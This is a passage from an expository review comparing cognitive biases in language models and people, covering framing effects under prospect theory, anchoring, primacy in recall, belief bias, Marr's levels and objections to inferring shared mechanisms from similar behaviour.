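In the disease problem, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of 278, or 93, so people should choose the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −418, so the gamble is better. The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, since the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options and can't cause it.

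A network that followed prospect theory would represent outcomes on a curved scale around a reference point, and the loss wording would change the represented value of both options before the network compared them. Another possibility is that a word such as "die" adds directly to the logit of the gamble without affecting any valuation. Both mechanisms would produce the same answers on the disease problem. Researchers could distinguish them by fitting a probe for each option's value on gambles with neutral wording and checking whether its readings differ between the gain and loss versions of the problem.

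Nobody seems to have done this, and the behavioural evidence only partly supports prospect theory. Six models showed the predicted reversal without extra information, but Payne's models took less risk under loss wording when advising on a career change. The arithmetic network trained by Zhu and colleagues developed curved scales that were steeper for losses, but it never chose between options.

### Solving the same problem in different ways

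Marr's levels, which separate the problem a system solves from its algorithm and its physical parts, help clarify what such comparisons can establish. Ku and colleagues illustrate the levels with flight. Every bird must deal with lift and drag, but some species flap and others soar, and their muscles and feathers do the physical work. In anchoring, the problem is to estimate a quantity when a possibly useful number is at hand, the algorithm might be averaging or copying, and the implementation consists of particular heads and connections.

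Ku and colleagues propose borrowing a method from cognitive science for each level. Researchers can compare a model with an ideal reasoner, infer its algorithm from errors and similarity judgements as psychologists do, and intervene on its parts as neuroscientists do in animals. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm and the implementation are hard to separate in neural networks, and that some researchers doubt every behaviour can be explained in terms of a function.

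People and models can match at the computational level while using quite different algorithms. Compressed number lines are an example. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe research in which young children and people with little formal education spaced numbers roughly logarithmically. Schooling makes the spacing more linear, although the compression persists when people estimate or deal with large numbers. If small numbers are more common in both people's experience and models' training text, both could have adapted to the same statistics without computing with numbers in the same way. Llama 3 8B also represents digits on circles, which the human findings don't require.

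The free-recall experiment, in which the researchers controlled the task, illustrates the same point. The recurrent network and the decoder-only transformers all showed primacy, although they store a list in quite different ways, while T5 learned the same task without showing primacy. The researchers therefore could not have predicted the bias from the task alone or identified the algorithm from the bias alone.

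Lieder and colleagues explain anchoring by people's limited resources, arguing that it is rational to stop adjusting an estimate when further accuracy isn't worth the time. A person saves effort by answering quickly, but a language model computes every layer whether or not the answer requires it. Even if people and models moved equally far towards an anchor, this reason for stopping early would apply only to people, unless the model was reasoning in writing and had learned to keep its reasoning short.

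### What a biased model can show about people

One argument for using models in psychology is that they can show a bias is possible without a faculty that some theory treats as essential. Some psychologists have explained the advantage of realistic rules in the Wason selection task by mechanisms for social reasoning that evolved in humans. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar advantage in language models, which did not evolve this way, and suggest that a more general explanation may be possible. But people wrote the training text, so a model could have learned the effects of those mechanisms without having the mechanisms themselves. The argument is much stronger for primacy. The noun-list networks could not rehearse, and they learned from random words, with nothing human to imitate except the task itself.

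Models also allow interventions that nobody could perform on a person. Psychologists studying belief bias can hurry people, distract them or change the instructions, but each of these probably affects several processes at once. Bertolazzi and colleagues could shift a model's activations along the plausibility direction without changing the input. Their findings apply to those models, and extending them to people would assume the similarity that is in dispute. Psychology benefits more indirectly, because building an intervention forces researchers to specify what a phrase such as "belief interferes with logic" means. The threshold and overlap explanations, for example, predict different changes under intervention.

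Mechanistic work on language models may be most useful to psychology as a source of new hypotheses. For example, models might resist anchors when they are confident simply because an anchor shifts the logits by a constant amount. The same could be true of people. Psychologists could ask people how likely they think each of several answers is, with and without an anchor, and check whether the change in log odds stays constant as confidence grows. A constant change would suggest that confident people resist anchors without correcting for them. The experiment would be worth doing even if models and people turned out to differ.

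Research on humans can also suggest hypotheses about models. Thinking aloud makes people worse at some tasks, such as classifying strings from an artificial grammar, recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions. Ku and colleagues report that chain of thought also made models worse at these tasks. This can help people decide when to let a model reason before answering, but it doesn't show that the harm has the same cause in people and models.

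The main objection to such comparisons is that similar behaviour can have different causes. Guest and Martin argued in 2023 that researchers often infer that a model has human processes because it behaves like a person, which doesn't follow even if human processes would produce that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that building a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, so any system researchers can build soon will at best imitate human cognition and may distort our picture of the mind.

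The logical point is correct, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds of a shared process after a match = odds before × P(match | shared process) / P(match | different process)

For anchoring, this ratio is close to 1 if the match is only that estimates move towards the anchor, because adjustment, retrieval, priming and plain copying all predict that. If a shared process would produce the match 90 percent of the time and a different process 80 percent of the time, the match raises the odds of a shared process by a factor of only 1.1. The elephant test is more demanding, because a system that copied numerals would fail it. If a shared process still passed 90 percent of the time and a different process only 20 percent, a pass would raise the odds by a factor of 4.5. Guest and Martin's objection therefore applies to most of the behavioural comparisons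 published so far, but better tests would answer much of it. Van Rooij and colleagues' objection doesn't affect the result on primacy, which needs only a network that recalls a list of 64 nouns, not an artificial mind.

Another objection is that models learned from text written by biased people, so a similar bias in models may be little more than imitation. Lampinen and colleagues take this possibility seriously for belief bias, though they also suggest that people and models could have developed the bias independently. They wrote new syllogisms, which prevents a model from reciting known answers but doesn't remove a bias it learned from the text.

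Models' errors differ from people's in ways that count against pure copying, since a model that had only absorbed human judgements should make the same kinds of mistake. The students' typical mistake was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, whereas most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested more often rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable one. Models also made different errors from people on the Wason task, although Lampinen and colleagues found that some models' errors looked more human when they scored the answers by raw probability. These differences don't rule out an influence from human text. Only training on text without human judgements could do that, and the proposed corpus about an invented world could also be used for this.

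The last objection is that a good fit to human data is weak evidence for a theory, particularly when the model is flexible. Risky choice is the clearest case. Zhu and colleagues predicted people's choices from the activations of their arithmetic network, using a regression with 960 inputs. Prospect theory has only a few parameters, and it also explains why people prefer the certain option when the outcomes are gains. The regression doesn't show whether people compute anything like the network's sums.

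Defenders of such models can reply that a flexible predictor has a different use: it gives an idea of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a simple theory leaves out. On the larger set of gambles, a small network trained directly on human choices explained about 11 percentage points more of the variance than prospect theory did. Psychologists can look for the gambles on which the two predictions differ most to see what a better theory would need to explain.
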